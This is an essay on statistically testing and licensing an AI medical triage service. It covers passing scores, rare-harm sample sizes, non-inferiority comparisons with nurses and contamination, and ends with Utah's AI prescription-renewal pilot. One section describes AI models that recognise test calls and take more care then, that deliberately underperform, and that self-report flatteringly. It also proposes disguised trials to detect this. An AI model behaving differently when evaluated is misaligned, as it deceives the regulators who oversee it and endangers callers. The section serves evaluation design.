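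A board may also be too reluctant to pass a system. *An empirical evaluation of using domain critical errors in a performance assessment* notes that licensing policymakers may tolerate needless failures more readily than unsafe passes because they take public protection seriously. Blame probably adds to this reluctance. If a licensed service sends a man with a heart attack to bed, his family knows which service did it, but if a tired nurse misses a heart attack that a refused service would have caught, nobody connects the death to the board's decision. A board that refuses a system it believes is 98% likely to be safe is using a licensing ratio of at least 49, meaning it treats an unsafe pass as at least 49 times as bad as a needless failure. It should publish that number with its reasons.

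## Deciding how many test cases are enough

Even with a well-chosen passing score, an unsafe service can pass by luck and a good one can fail. Before the test, the board should calculate how many cases it needs to make both errors unlikely.

### Luck near the passing score

The standard error of measurement is the typical gap between a candidate's score on one version of a test and the average the same candidate would get over many versions. If the passing score is 70 and the standard error is 3, a candidate whose average is exactly 70 passes about half the time.

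The board can make this rarer by requiring a higher score. On a bell curve, only 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the average. With an average of 70 and a standard error of 3, that cutoff is 70 + 1.645 × 3 = 74.9.

| Candidate's true level | Chance of passing at 70 | Chance of passing at 74.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 70 | 50% | 5% |
| 73 | 84% | 26% |
| 76 | 98% | 64% |

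As the lower rows show, a competent candidate with a true score of 73 now fails three times out of four. A board may accept this if it considers unsafe passes much worse than needless failures.

For an AI, it is better to reduce the error itself. If the questions are drawn independently and at random from all possible questions, the standard error for a candidate who would get 70% of all possible questions right is the square root of 70 × 30 ÷ n, where n is the number of questions on the test. That is 4.6 percentage points with 100 questions, 3 with about 230 and 1 with 2,100. An AI can answer 2,100 questions, which is more than any nurse could sit through, and the board would then need to require a score of only 71.6%.

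### When the NCLEX stops

The NCLEX reduces the number of questions it needs by varying the length of the test. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the computer re-estimates a candidate's ability after every answer and stops once it is 95% certain that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. An early description of the computerised exam from Mountain Measurement says the ability estimate must differ from the passing standard by 1.65 standard errors, the same multiplier as above.

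Some candidates are so close to the standard that the test reaches the maximum number of questions without meeting the 95% confidence requirement. The computer then drops that requirement and passes anyone whose final estimate is at or above the standard. The same rule applies to candidates who run out of time after answering the minimum number of questions. A nurse whose true ability is exactly at the standard therefore still has about an even chance of passing.

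A board testing an AI doesn't need such a lenient fallback. Testers can make more calls, and the service should fail if the result is still unclear after a maximum number set in advance. But testers shouldn't check an ordinary 95% interval after every call and stop as soon as it shows the service passing, because a borderline service would get hundreds of chances to pass by luck. Statisticians have stricter limits for repeated checks, but fixing the number of calls beforehand is simpler.

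### Harms too rare to appear in a test

A clean record doesn't prove that an error never happens. If a service misses a share p of emergencies, its chance of handling n independent emergencies without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n cases without a failure, the board can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3 ÷ n rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a serious adverse event with a new operation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, for side effects that never appeared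 in a trial. For 250 cases, the number in Utah's rule for AI prescription renewals, the limit is 1.2% if none fail.

To show that the triage service misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, testers need about 3,000 emergency calls without a miss. Only 5% of the line's calls are emergencies, so a random sample would need 60,000 calls, more than seven months of the line's traffic. Under the test plan, in which 40% of calls are emergencies, 7,500 would be enough.

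The health line's own standard allows one missed emergency per 1,000 *calls*, not per 1,000 emergencies. Because 50 of those calls are emergencies, the service may miss 1 emergency in 50, or 2%. Showing that a system meets this standard takes only 150 emergency calls without a miss. The stricter limit of 1 miss in 1,000 emergencies suits a critical error.

A realistic mix of test cases can include too few emergencies to measure how well a model recognises them. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 models on 45 real cases, chosen in the proportions in which people ask about them online, and only two were emergencies. Nearly every model recognised both on all ten attempts, but repeated attempts don't add new cases, and the 95% confidence interval for two out of two is 16% to 100%.

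Requiring a perfect record also fails many good services. A service that misses 1% of emergencies, half the health line's limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 150 of them without a miss. The board can allow some misses if it makes the test longer. In each row below, a service that truly misses 2% of emergencies has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Emergency calls in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a service with a 1% miss rate passes |
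|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 22% |
| 240 | 1 | 31% |
| 390 | 3 | 45% |
| 850 | 10 | 76% |

If the board applied the 2% limit separately to plain and hidden emergencies and chose the last row, it would need at least 850 calls of each kind. Plain emergencies make up 15% of the test plan, so the whole test would have about 5,700 calls. At ten minutes a call, that is 950 hours, or a week's work for 24 actors. This is a modest amount of work for a service that will take 100,000 calls a year.

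### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

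Even this estimate assumed a perfect record. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, having an 80% chance of demonstrating it would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. If they were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so demonstrating a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take only 161 million miles.

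Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't prove self-driving cars safe before the public used them. Fleets then grew far beyond 100 cars. IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles. That is more than enough to judge injuries, but just short of the 275 million needed to judge deaths, even if nobody had died. Waymo also gathered much of this evidence while already carrying passengers.

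One objection is that the calculation ignores everything else people know about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without good reasons to think it safe, so we should ask how much the driving adds to those reasons. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly argues that, for medical events nobody has yet seen, it is "better to be candid than conservative" and use all the evidence.

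That is sound advice when the earlier evidence is good. A board could reasonably count an independent test of the service's previous version as evidence if the changes since then were small. But as the mailing-list post acknowledges, how confident a board can be after a safe record depends heavily on its earlier confidence. If that earlier confidence comes mainly from the developer, the board should stay with 3 ÷ n.

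### Showing that the AI is no worse than the nurses

The board may also want to compare the AI directly with the nurses it would replace. No test can prove that two miss rates are identical, so before the test the board has to decide how much higher the AI's miss rate could be than the nurses' and still be acceptable. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin.

Suppose rested nurses with their usual software take 400 emergency calls and miss 8, or 2%. The AI takes 400 and misses 14, or 3.5%. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +4. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the AI is as good as the nurses. The interval also includes a difference of 4 points, which would mean the AI misses 6% of emergencies, three times the nurses' rate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026)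 calls it invalid to treat an interval that contains zero as evidence that two methods are alike. Smaller tests are less likely to find a significant difference, so if developers could claim equivalence whenever they found none, they would benefit from testing less.

A non-inferiority test reverses that incentive. With a margin of 1 point, an AI passes only if the upper end of the interval is below +1. This AI fails, and a smaller test would have made passing even harder.

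The margin should be based on how much harm it would allow. On this line, a margin of 1 percentage point would allow one extra missed emergency per 2,000 calls, or 50 a year, which the board might accept in exchange for much shorter waits. Margins from other fields are a poor guide. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) lists three large medical trials with margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 percentage points. Even the strictest, from a trial concerning blood clots and deaths, would let the AI miss 5.5% of emergencies when the nurses miss 2%.

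*Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a paper on AI that detects seizures in newborns, instead derives the margin from how much human experts differ from one another, using the smallest bound it calculates. This suits work in which good experts disagree. It suits triage less well, because missing a heart attack is an error and a few careless nurses could widen the margin.

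Testing the AI on more cases doesn't make the estimate of human performance more precise. With 400 nurse calls and a 2% miss rate, the nurses' result is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, so an AI as good as the nurses would usually fail a test with a 1-point margin, even if it took a million calls. To give it an 80% chance of passing, nurses would have to take about 1,500 emergency calls. If the AI's true miss rate were 1%, about 400 nurse calls would be enough. These are minimums, because calls taken by the same nurse tend to have similar results.

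Human performance also changes. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A board should therefore renew an old baseline, but it should always do so by measuring people rather than the previous version of the AI. If each new version only had to come within 1 percentage point of the one before, five updates could raise the miss rate from 2% to almost 7%.

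### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used a non-inferiority test for AI in breast cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers.

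The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or, after a woman's last scheduled screening, within two years. This is a good measure of safety because interval cancers, like missed emergencies, occur in people whom the service wrongly reassured. The margin was 20%, so the AI group's rate could be up to 1.2 times the standard group's.

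The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The confidence interval also included 1, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The result was closer than the size of the trial suggests. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, which imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. By a standard approximation that reproduces the published confidence interval, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have put its upper end at 1.21.

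The conclusion is more convincing because screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But radiologists still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using AI to assist them and can't justify replacing them.

### Many versions of one call

That trial took 20 months to enrol its participants, but an AI can answer thousands of written cases in a day. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes an automated process that produced 32,621 clinical scenarios. The danger is that testers will produce thousands of cases by rewording a few.

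Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and presented each to ChatGPT Health in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The tool's 52% rate of missed emergencies is based on 64 of these responses, which therefore came from only four written cases. Treating the 64 responses as independent gives an interval of about 12 percentage points either way, which is far too narrow.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for the similarity of related questions. A common approximation gives the number of independent cases that a set of n responses is worth:

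effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of versions of each case, and r measures how closely the results for versions of the same case agree, from 0 (no more than for different cases) to 1 (completely). Suppose testers write 100 emergencies in 30 versions each and the service misses none of the 3,000. If r is 0, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.1%. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 calls give as much information as 194 independent ones, and the limit is about 1.5%. If r is 1, they give as much as 100, and the limit is 3%.

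Testers can't estimate r from a clean record, because that requires seeing whether misses come in groups. The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't help either, since with no misses it gives a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. It is safer to count each emergency once, however many reworded versions of it the service handles. Rewording is still a good way to find faults. To add to the count, testers can write scripts from recordings of different real emergency calls, of which this line gets 5,000 a year.

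Automated grading adds more uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored variation from the choice of AI grader and its instructions. If a grader detects only 80% of missed emergencies, the number of clean calls needed rises from 3,000 to 3,750. Checking whether the service sent a caller to hospital doesn't require an AI grader, but scoring against a rubric might.

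### Right on average and right every time

An AI may handle the same call correctly once and wrongly the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI programming systems ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each system's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. This happened even at temperature 0, which should in theory remove the randomness.

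These were small or open models, but other models have the same problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. Models that could do a task often failed on some runs, and over two years of releases reliability improved much less than accuracy.

In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one system solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% figure is useless for licensing a triage system because a caller doesn't get the best of five answers, but choosing between the other two figures is harder.

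Requiring success on every run can favour the wrong system. Suppose services C and D both recognise 98% of emergencies. C always misses the same 2%, while D has a 2% chance of missing each emergency on each run. Over five runs, C is right every time on 98% of emergencies and D on only 90%. Yet they miss the same number of callers, and a caller whom C wrongly reassures will get the same answer if they ring back. C's fault is easier to find and correct, but C is no safer than D until someone corrects it.

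A model that fails a task five times out of five is perfectly consistent on that task by the measure Rabanser and colleagues use. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that a model still underestimated urgent symptoms under settings that made its triage advice more reproducible.

The board should use average success for the miss rate, because each caller gets one run. Testers should use most of their calls to cover different emergencies. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that adding distinct scenarios always reduces the uncertainty of a benchmark score. Repeated runs are more useful for calls involving the listed critical errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends extra runs where mistakes have more serious consequences, with the minimum acceptable results set beforehand. If a service tells a caller with crushing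 chest pain to stay at home in one run out of 50, a single test call will probably miss the fault, but about one in 50 real callers with that symptom will get that advice.

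## Checking that the score means the same for an AI as for a person

A test of 5,700 calls can show how often a service correctly handles similar calls. But boards treat a nurse's answers to a hundred or so examination questions as evidence that she can do the whole job, including parts that no question covered, such as calming a frightened caller. This works because people who have the tested abilities usually have the untested ones too. Before a board interprets an AI's score the same way, it needs to know whether this is also true of the AI.

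### What examination scores predict about people

The best evidence is about doctors. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by their patients. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). About 35 in every 1,000 patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly 3 deaths per 1,000.

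Supervisors' ratings from the end of training predicted none of the outcomes Gray and colleagues measured. This is a problem for boards that rely on supervisors to notice what an examination misses. Supervisors may still be good at stopping the few plainly unsafe trainees, who would never appear in a study of practising doctors.

ABIM (2025), the American board that certifies internal medicine specialists, reported the same 8% difference for its continuing assessment in a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors. The doctors could look up answers during that assessment, so memory alone doesn't explain its link with patients' survival.

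*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' scores on the US medical licensing examination with patient deaths in hospital, using records of 150,907 patients and 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient died in hospital (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). But differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of dying, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Both this study and ABIM's come from organisations with an interest in showing that examinations work.

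The results are mixed. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 101,251 heart attack patients in which certified doctors gave the recommended treatments more often, but their patients were no more likely to survive.

The evidence for lawyers is weaker still. *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) compared Nevada lawyers' bar examination scores with ratings from their supervisors, peers and judges, and found little relationship. According to Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), 37% of the 1,414 eligible lawyers took part, and only the judges' ratings correlated even modestly with the written parts of the examination. Everyone in the study had been admitted to the bar, so the people with the lowest scores were missing, which makes any correlation look smaller than it is. Nevada has changed its examination anyway. According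 to *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (Weatherford, 2025), the version its Supreme Court approved in May 2025 includes supervised work with clients.

A person's score predicts their performance, but only loosely. These figures don't carry over to an AI, because they describe how results vary among people with similar training. A model that scores in the top quarter of doctors won't necessarily achieve the 8% reduction in deaths.

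### Passing a wine-tasting test without tasting wine

*Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing* (Noever and Ciolino, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a large set of multiple-choice practice tests for professional certificates. The model scored above 70% on the tests for sommeliers and beer tasters. A person with that score has almost certainly drunk a good deal of wine, so a restaurant could reasonably infer a trained palate from correct answers about tannin. The model had only read about wine, so nobody could infer a palate from its answers, even though they were just as correct as a sommelier's.

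A triage nurse's written answers support the same kind of inference. If she knows that diabetics can have painless heart attacks, she has probably met patients with diabetes and can tell when one sounds ill. An AI that gives the same answer may have learned only that sentence.

Part of the inference drawn from a person's score also holds for an AI. If the questions are a random sample of a certain kind, the score estimates how many others of that kind the AI would get right. A low score still indicates a problem, because a service that lacks knowledge of painless heart attacks can't ask callers the right questions. But inferring untested skills from correct answers requires separate evidence.

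### Questions the model has seen before

Even the estimate for similar questions is wrong if the model met the test during training, a problem that AI researchers call contamination. Suppose a share s of the questions was in the training data and the model gets all of those right. If it would get a share k of new questions right, its score is

score = s + (1 − s) × k

Suppose a model has seen 30% of the test questions and answers all of those correctly. If it gets 60% of the new questions right, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. It would pass the health line's written test, where the passing score is 70%, but fail an entirely new version by ten points.

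Noever and Ciolino used practice tests available online, and thought the model probably did well because there are many web pages on subjects such as wine. Human candidates also study old papers, but few could memorise every question bank on the internet.

The remedy is to write new questions and compare the AI's scores on the old and new ones. With 100 old questions and 100 new ones, the 12-point drop in this example is less than two standard errors, so luck could explain it. With 400 of each, the same drop is more than three and a half standard errors. Working nurses should take both sets too, because the new questions may be harder. In the Microsoft study of difficult diagnoses, the AI did no worse on the newest cases, which is reassuring to the extent that those cases appeared after its training.

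Once testers send new questions to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer may have a copy, so the board should either run the test on computers it controls or retire the questions afterwards.

### Right answers in one format

A model can also do well on questions it has never seen by exploiting their format. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this with MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of medical licensing examinations. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A candidate who had worked out the original answer should still get the mark by rejecting the other options.

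All six models did worse on the altered questions, by 9 to 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 93% to 84%, while Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't, fell from 81% to 43%. The others were o3-mini, which is also a reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all six, and they might lose less, since the two reasoning models lost the least.

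Bedi and colleagues treat the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. They may be right, but they did not give the altered questions to people. Ruling out every option is harder than recognising the best one, so doctors would probably lose marks too. A board could test this by giving both versions to nurses. If the nurses lose 5 points and the AI loses 30, the AI's original score depended on the format much more than the nurses' scores did.

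Whether people or models score higher can even depend on the task. When Li and colleagues gave family doctors the same tests as their ten models, the models generally beat the doctors on multiple-choice questions. On written cases that called for a diagnosis and a treatment plan, only the best model matched doctors with less than five years' experience. A licensing board can use multiple-choice questions for people because those who do well on them tend to manage real cases well too, but that link was weak for these models.

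In 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that format still affected results, with more emergencies missed in free answers than in lettered ones, partly because of the graders' scale. Callers to the health line don't offer lettered options, so the written test can't replace the test calls, though it can screen out weak systems.

### Good advice that never reaches the user

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial of ordinary people using a chatbot to decide whether they need medical care. Three doctors wrote ten new scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each.

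The team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned each at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Members of the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The trial took place in autumn 2024, so all three models are now old.

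| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A language model playing the patient, with a chatbot's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

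In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and users were poor at picking the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

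Tests without real users would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Simulated patients were little better. Their results were too uniform, with all ten attempts right or all ten wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real users.

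The trial has limits. Participants earned £2.25 and weren't ill, and somebody with real chest pain might pay more attention or be too frightened to follow the advice. The models were general chatbots that let the user lead the conversation, whereas a triage service should question the caller as a nurse does. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it's unclear whether users will benefit.

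Trained actors are therefore not enough to test the triage service, because they know the script and give clear answers to clear questions. Some test calls should come from members of the public who have read a description of their symptoms once and then have to explain them. Testers should also ask each caller afterwards what they would do next. If the service makes the right decision in 98% of emergencies but one caller in ten misunderstands the advice, only about 88% of callers with emergencies would go to hospital. Callers misunderstand nurses too, so testers should measure the human baseline the same way.

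### Equal totals, opposite weaknesses

Testing specialists have a name for the property that lets a board compare scores across groups. A test has measurement invariance if two candidates with the same competence have the same chance of giving any particular answer, whichever group they belong to:

chance of an answer, given competence and group = chance of that answer, given competence alone

Boards usually worry about whether a score means the same for every candidate when a mathematics question is so wordy that it disadvantages those working in a second language. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that nobody should interpret an AI's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait until someone has checked for invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in AI systems as in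 people. They compare skipping this check to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

To find the questions responsible, specialists look for differential item functioning, where candidates from two groups do equally well on the rest of a test but differ on one question. Suppose a group of nurses and an AI both score 70 marks on the other questions, but 90% of the nurses recognise that a caller is a child and the AI does so in 50% of its runs. The nurses' odds are 9 to 1 and the AI's are 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 9. A common guideline counts a ratio of 2 as large.

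Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied this to a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken. They gave the test 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%. One of the two statistical methods flagged ten of the 22 questions. The table shows four of those ten, chosen because the averages nearly match.

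| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% |
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% |
| Average | 67.2% | 67.5% |

A chatbot that can answer question 19 may still get question 7 wrong. A teacher wouldn't expect this, because almost every student got question 7 right. These real chatbots have the same kind of uneven profile as the invented AI on the health line's written test.

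The method matches candidates on their scores for the rest of the test, so the match is doubtful if many of those questions also work differently for the AI. Zeinfeld and colleagues also pooled old and new chatbots, and repeated runs of one chatbot are not separate candidates. A board can use the flagged questions to decide where to test further, but they aren't precise measurements of a weakness. The board should also copy a control from the study, in which Zeinfeld and colleagues put random groups of students in the chatbots' place to see how often the method gave a false alarm.

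*Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) also placed people and AI systems on the same scales. It applied item response theory, the family of statistical models behind the NCLEX's logit scale, to the answers of 155 quiz players and about 70 AI systems. The study scored every candidate on five skills rather than a single ability, and estimated how much each question depended on each skill. People did better when the clues were indirect and required interpretation, while large models such as GPT-4 Turbo did better when a question asked for a specific fact. Those models are old and their strengths may have shifted, but measuring several skills can reveal an uneven profile that a single score hides.

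Question difficulty doesn't transfer reliably between people and AI models either. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the answers of 18 models with those of human test takers and found no model reliable enough to try out new questions in place of people.

A board needs invariance when it treats a score on one task as evidence about another, as it does whenever it relies on a written test. It can still learn how often a service sends emergencies to hospital without invariance, provided that the test calls resemble real ones. It can count the emergencies the AI misses and compare them with those nurses miss on the same calls, without deciding whether the AI has competence in the human sense. Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, points out that an established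 human survey of values lacks it between countries.

### Candidates who behave differently in a test

An examination also assumes that candidates try their best and will work much the same way when nobody is watching. Almost every nurse wants to pass, and colleagues would soon notice a nurse who became careless afterwards. Neither assumption can be relied on for an AI. Developers and government testers reported in 2026 that some models recognise tests, and that a model may perform below its ability on certain tasks.

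A model that takes extra care during tests is more dangerous to the public than one that holds back, which may fail needlessly. Suppose the triage service misses 1% of emergencies when it recognises a test call and 5% when it doesn't, and it recognises nine test calls in ten. Its measured miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%, which is within the health line's limit of 2%, but it misses 5% of emergencies on real calls.

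Asking the model about its own conduct won't expose this. Boards check human candidates' character separately, but integrity questionnaires work badly as an equivalent check on models. According to *GYROval*, Meyer and colleagues gave 29 of them to 56 models. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, and the correlation between their answers to the two kinds of statement was −0.69 to −0.82. For the models it was +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that gives every statement the same answer can still get a normal-looking average, because the opposite statements cancel out.

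Models' answers to questionnaires also don't match their behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the models with the most sexist behaviour in practical tasks tended to get the least sexist questionnaire scores.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which models described themselves more flatteringly as they answered more questions in a session, apparently because they had picked up signs of an evaluation. The effect was stronger in more capable models. Each test call should therefore be a separate session with no memory of earlier calls, since a run of emergencies at eight times the normal rate would also be a sign of a test.

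A stronger check is a disguised trial. Once the service takes some real calls under a nurse's supervision, testers can mix in calls from actors, who use ordinary telephones at unpredictable times. The testers then compare the miss rate on these calls with the miss rate in the open test. With 400 emergency calls in each test, they would detect a gap as large as the one above about four times in five. They could still fail to detect a small gap, and an AI might detect something about actors that people don't.

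### Testing the job itself

Defenders of AI testing can fairly reply that people have the same faults. Students cram from old papers and forget the material within weeks, and learner drivers check their mirrors more often with an examiner in the car. Evidence from medicine and law shows that even a score that a person earned honestly predicts performance at work only loosely. Boards accept these weaknesses in people, so it would be unreasonable to demand that an AI's score predict its performance at work perfectly.

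An AI can also take a far longer test than a nurse, whose board has to infer most of her competence from a small sample. The AI's test can include callers of every age and accent, at any hour, so it can cover more of the job and leave the board less to infer.

That advantage is limited to situations the testers thought of. A nurse who gets a new kind of call can use the judgement she relies on in the rest of her life, and the board has long experience of how well that works in nurses. It has no such experience of a new AI system, and testing the system on more calls of familiar kinds won't provide it.

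Only results from real callers can show whether the score means the same for an AI as for a person. Researchers checked medical examinations by comparing the results of patients whose doctors had different scores, using thousands of doctors. A single AI has only one score, but the board can compare the test's prediction with what happens on real calls. Suppose the test predicts one missed emergency per 1,000 calls, and the service then makes decisions on 4,000 real calls while a nurse checks each one. The board should expect about four misses. If the nurse's checks and hospital records reveal 12, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because it would produce at least 12 misses in only about one in 1,000 such trials. The test was easier than the job, and the board should withdraw the pass until it knows why.

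## A worked case: Utah's thresholds for AI prescription renewals

Utah has run this kind of check, in which an AI makes decisions about real patients while a professional reviews each one. The state let AI systems renew prescriptions without first giving them an exam. It judges them mainly by their agreement rate, which is how often their decisions match a human reviewer's. One of its agreements with AI companies sets a passing score for that rate.

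### Permission without a licence

In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the office can waive specific rules for a limited time so the state can test an AI product and report the findings to the legislature. A company submits a safety plan, and if the office accepts it, the two sign a regulatory mitigation agreement.

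The first such agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The parties signed it in October 2025. The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces Utah's licensing laws, not to act against Doctronic for letting an AI authorise renewals. The division also won't discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. The agreement isn't a licence, and it says that the state doesn't endorse the product. A patient who is harmed can still sue.

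### Doctronic's benchmarks

Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the medicine. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The eligible medicines, about 190 in all, include drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The AI also checks a record of the patient's prescriptions from Surescripts, a prescription network. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy. Otherwise the AI passes the case to a physician.

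Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two chief executives are among the study's authors. The study also tested the treatment of new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug.

Part 3C of the proposal divides the pilot into three phases.

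| Phase | Cases | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets the renewal | Share of eligible requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
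| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

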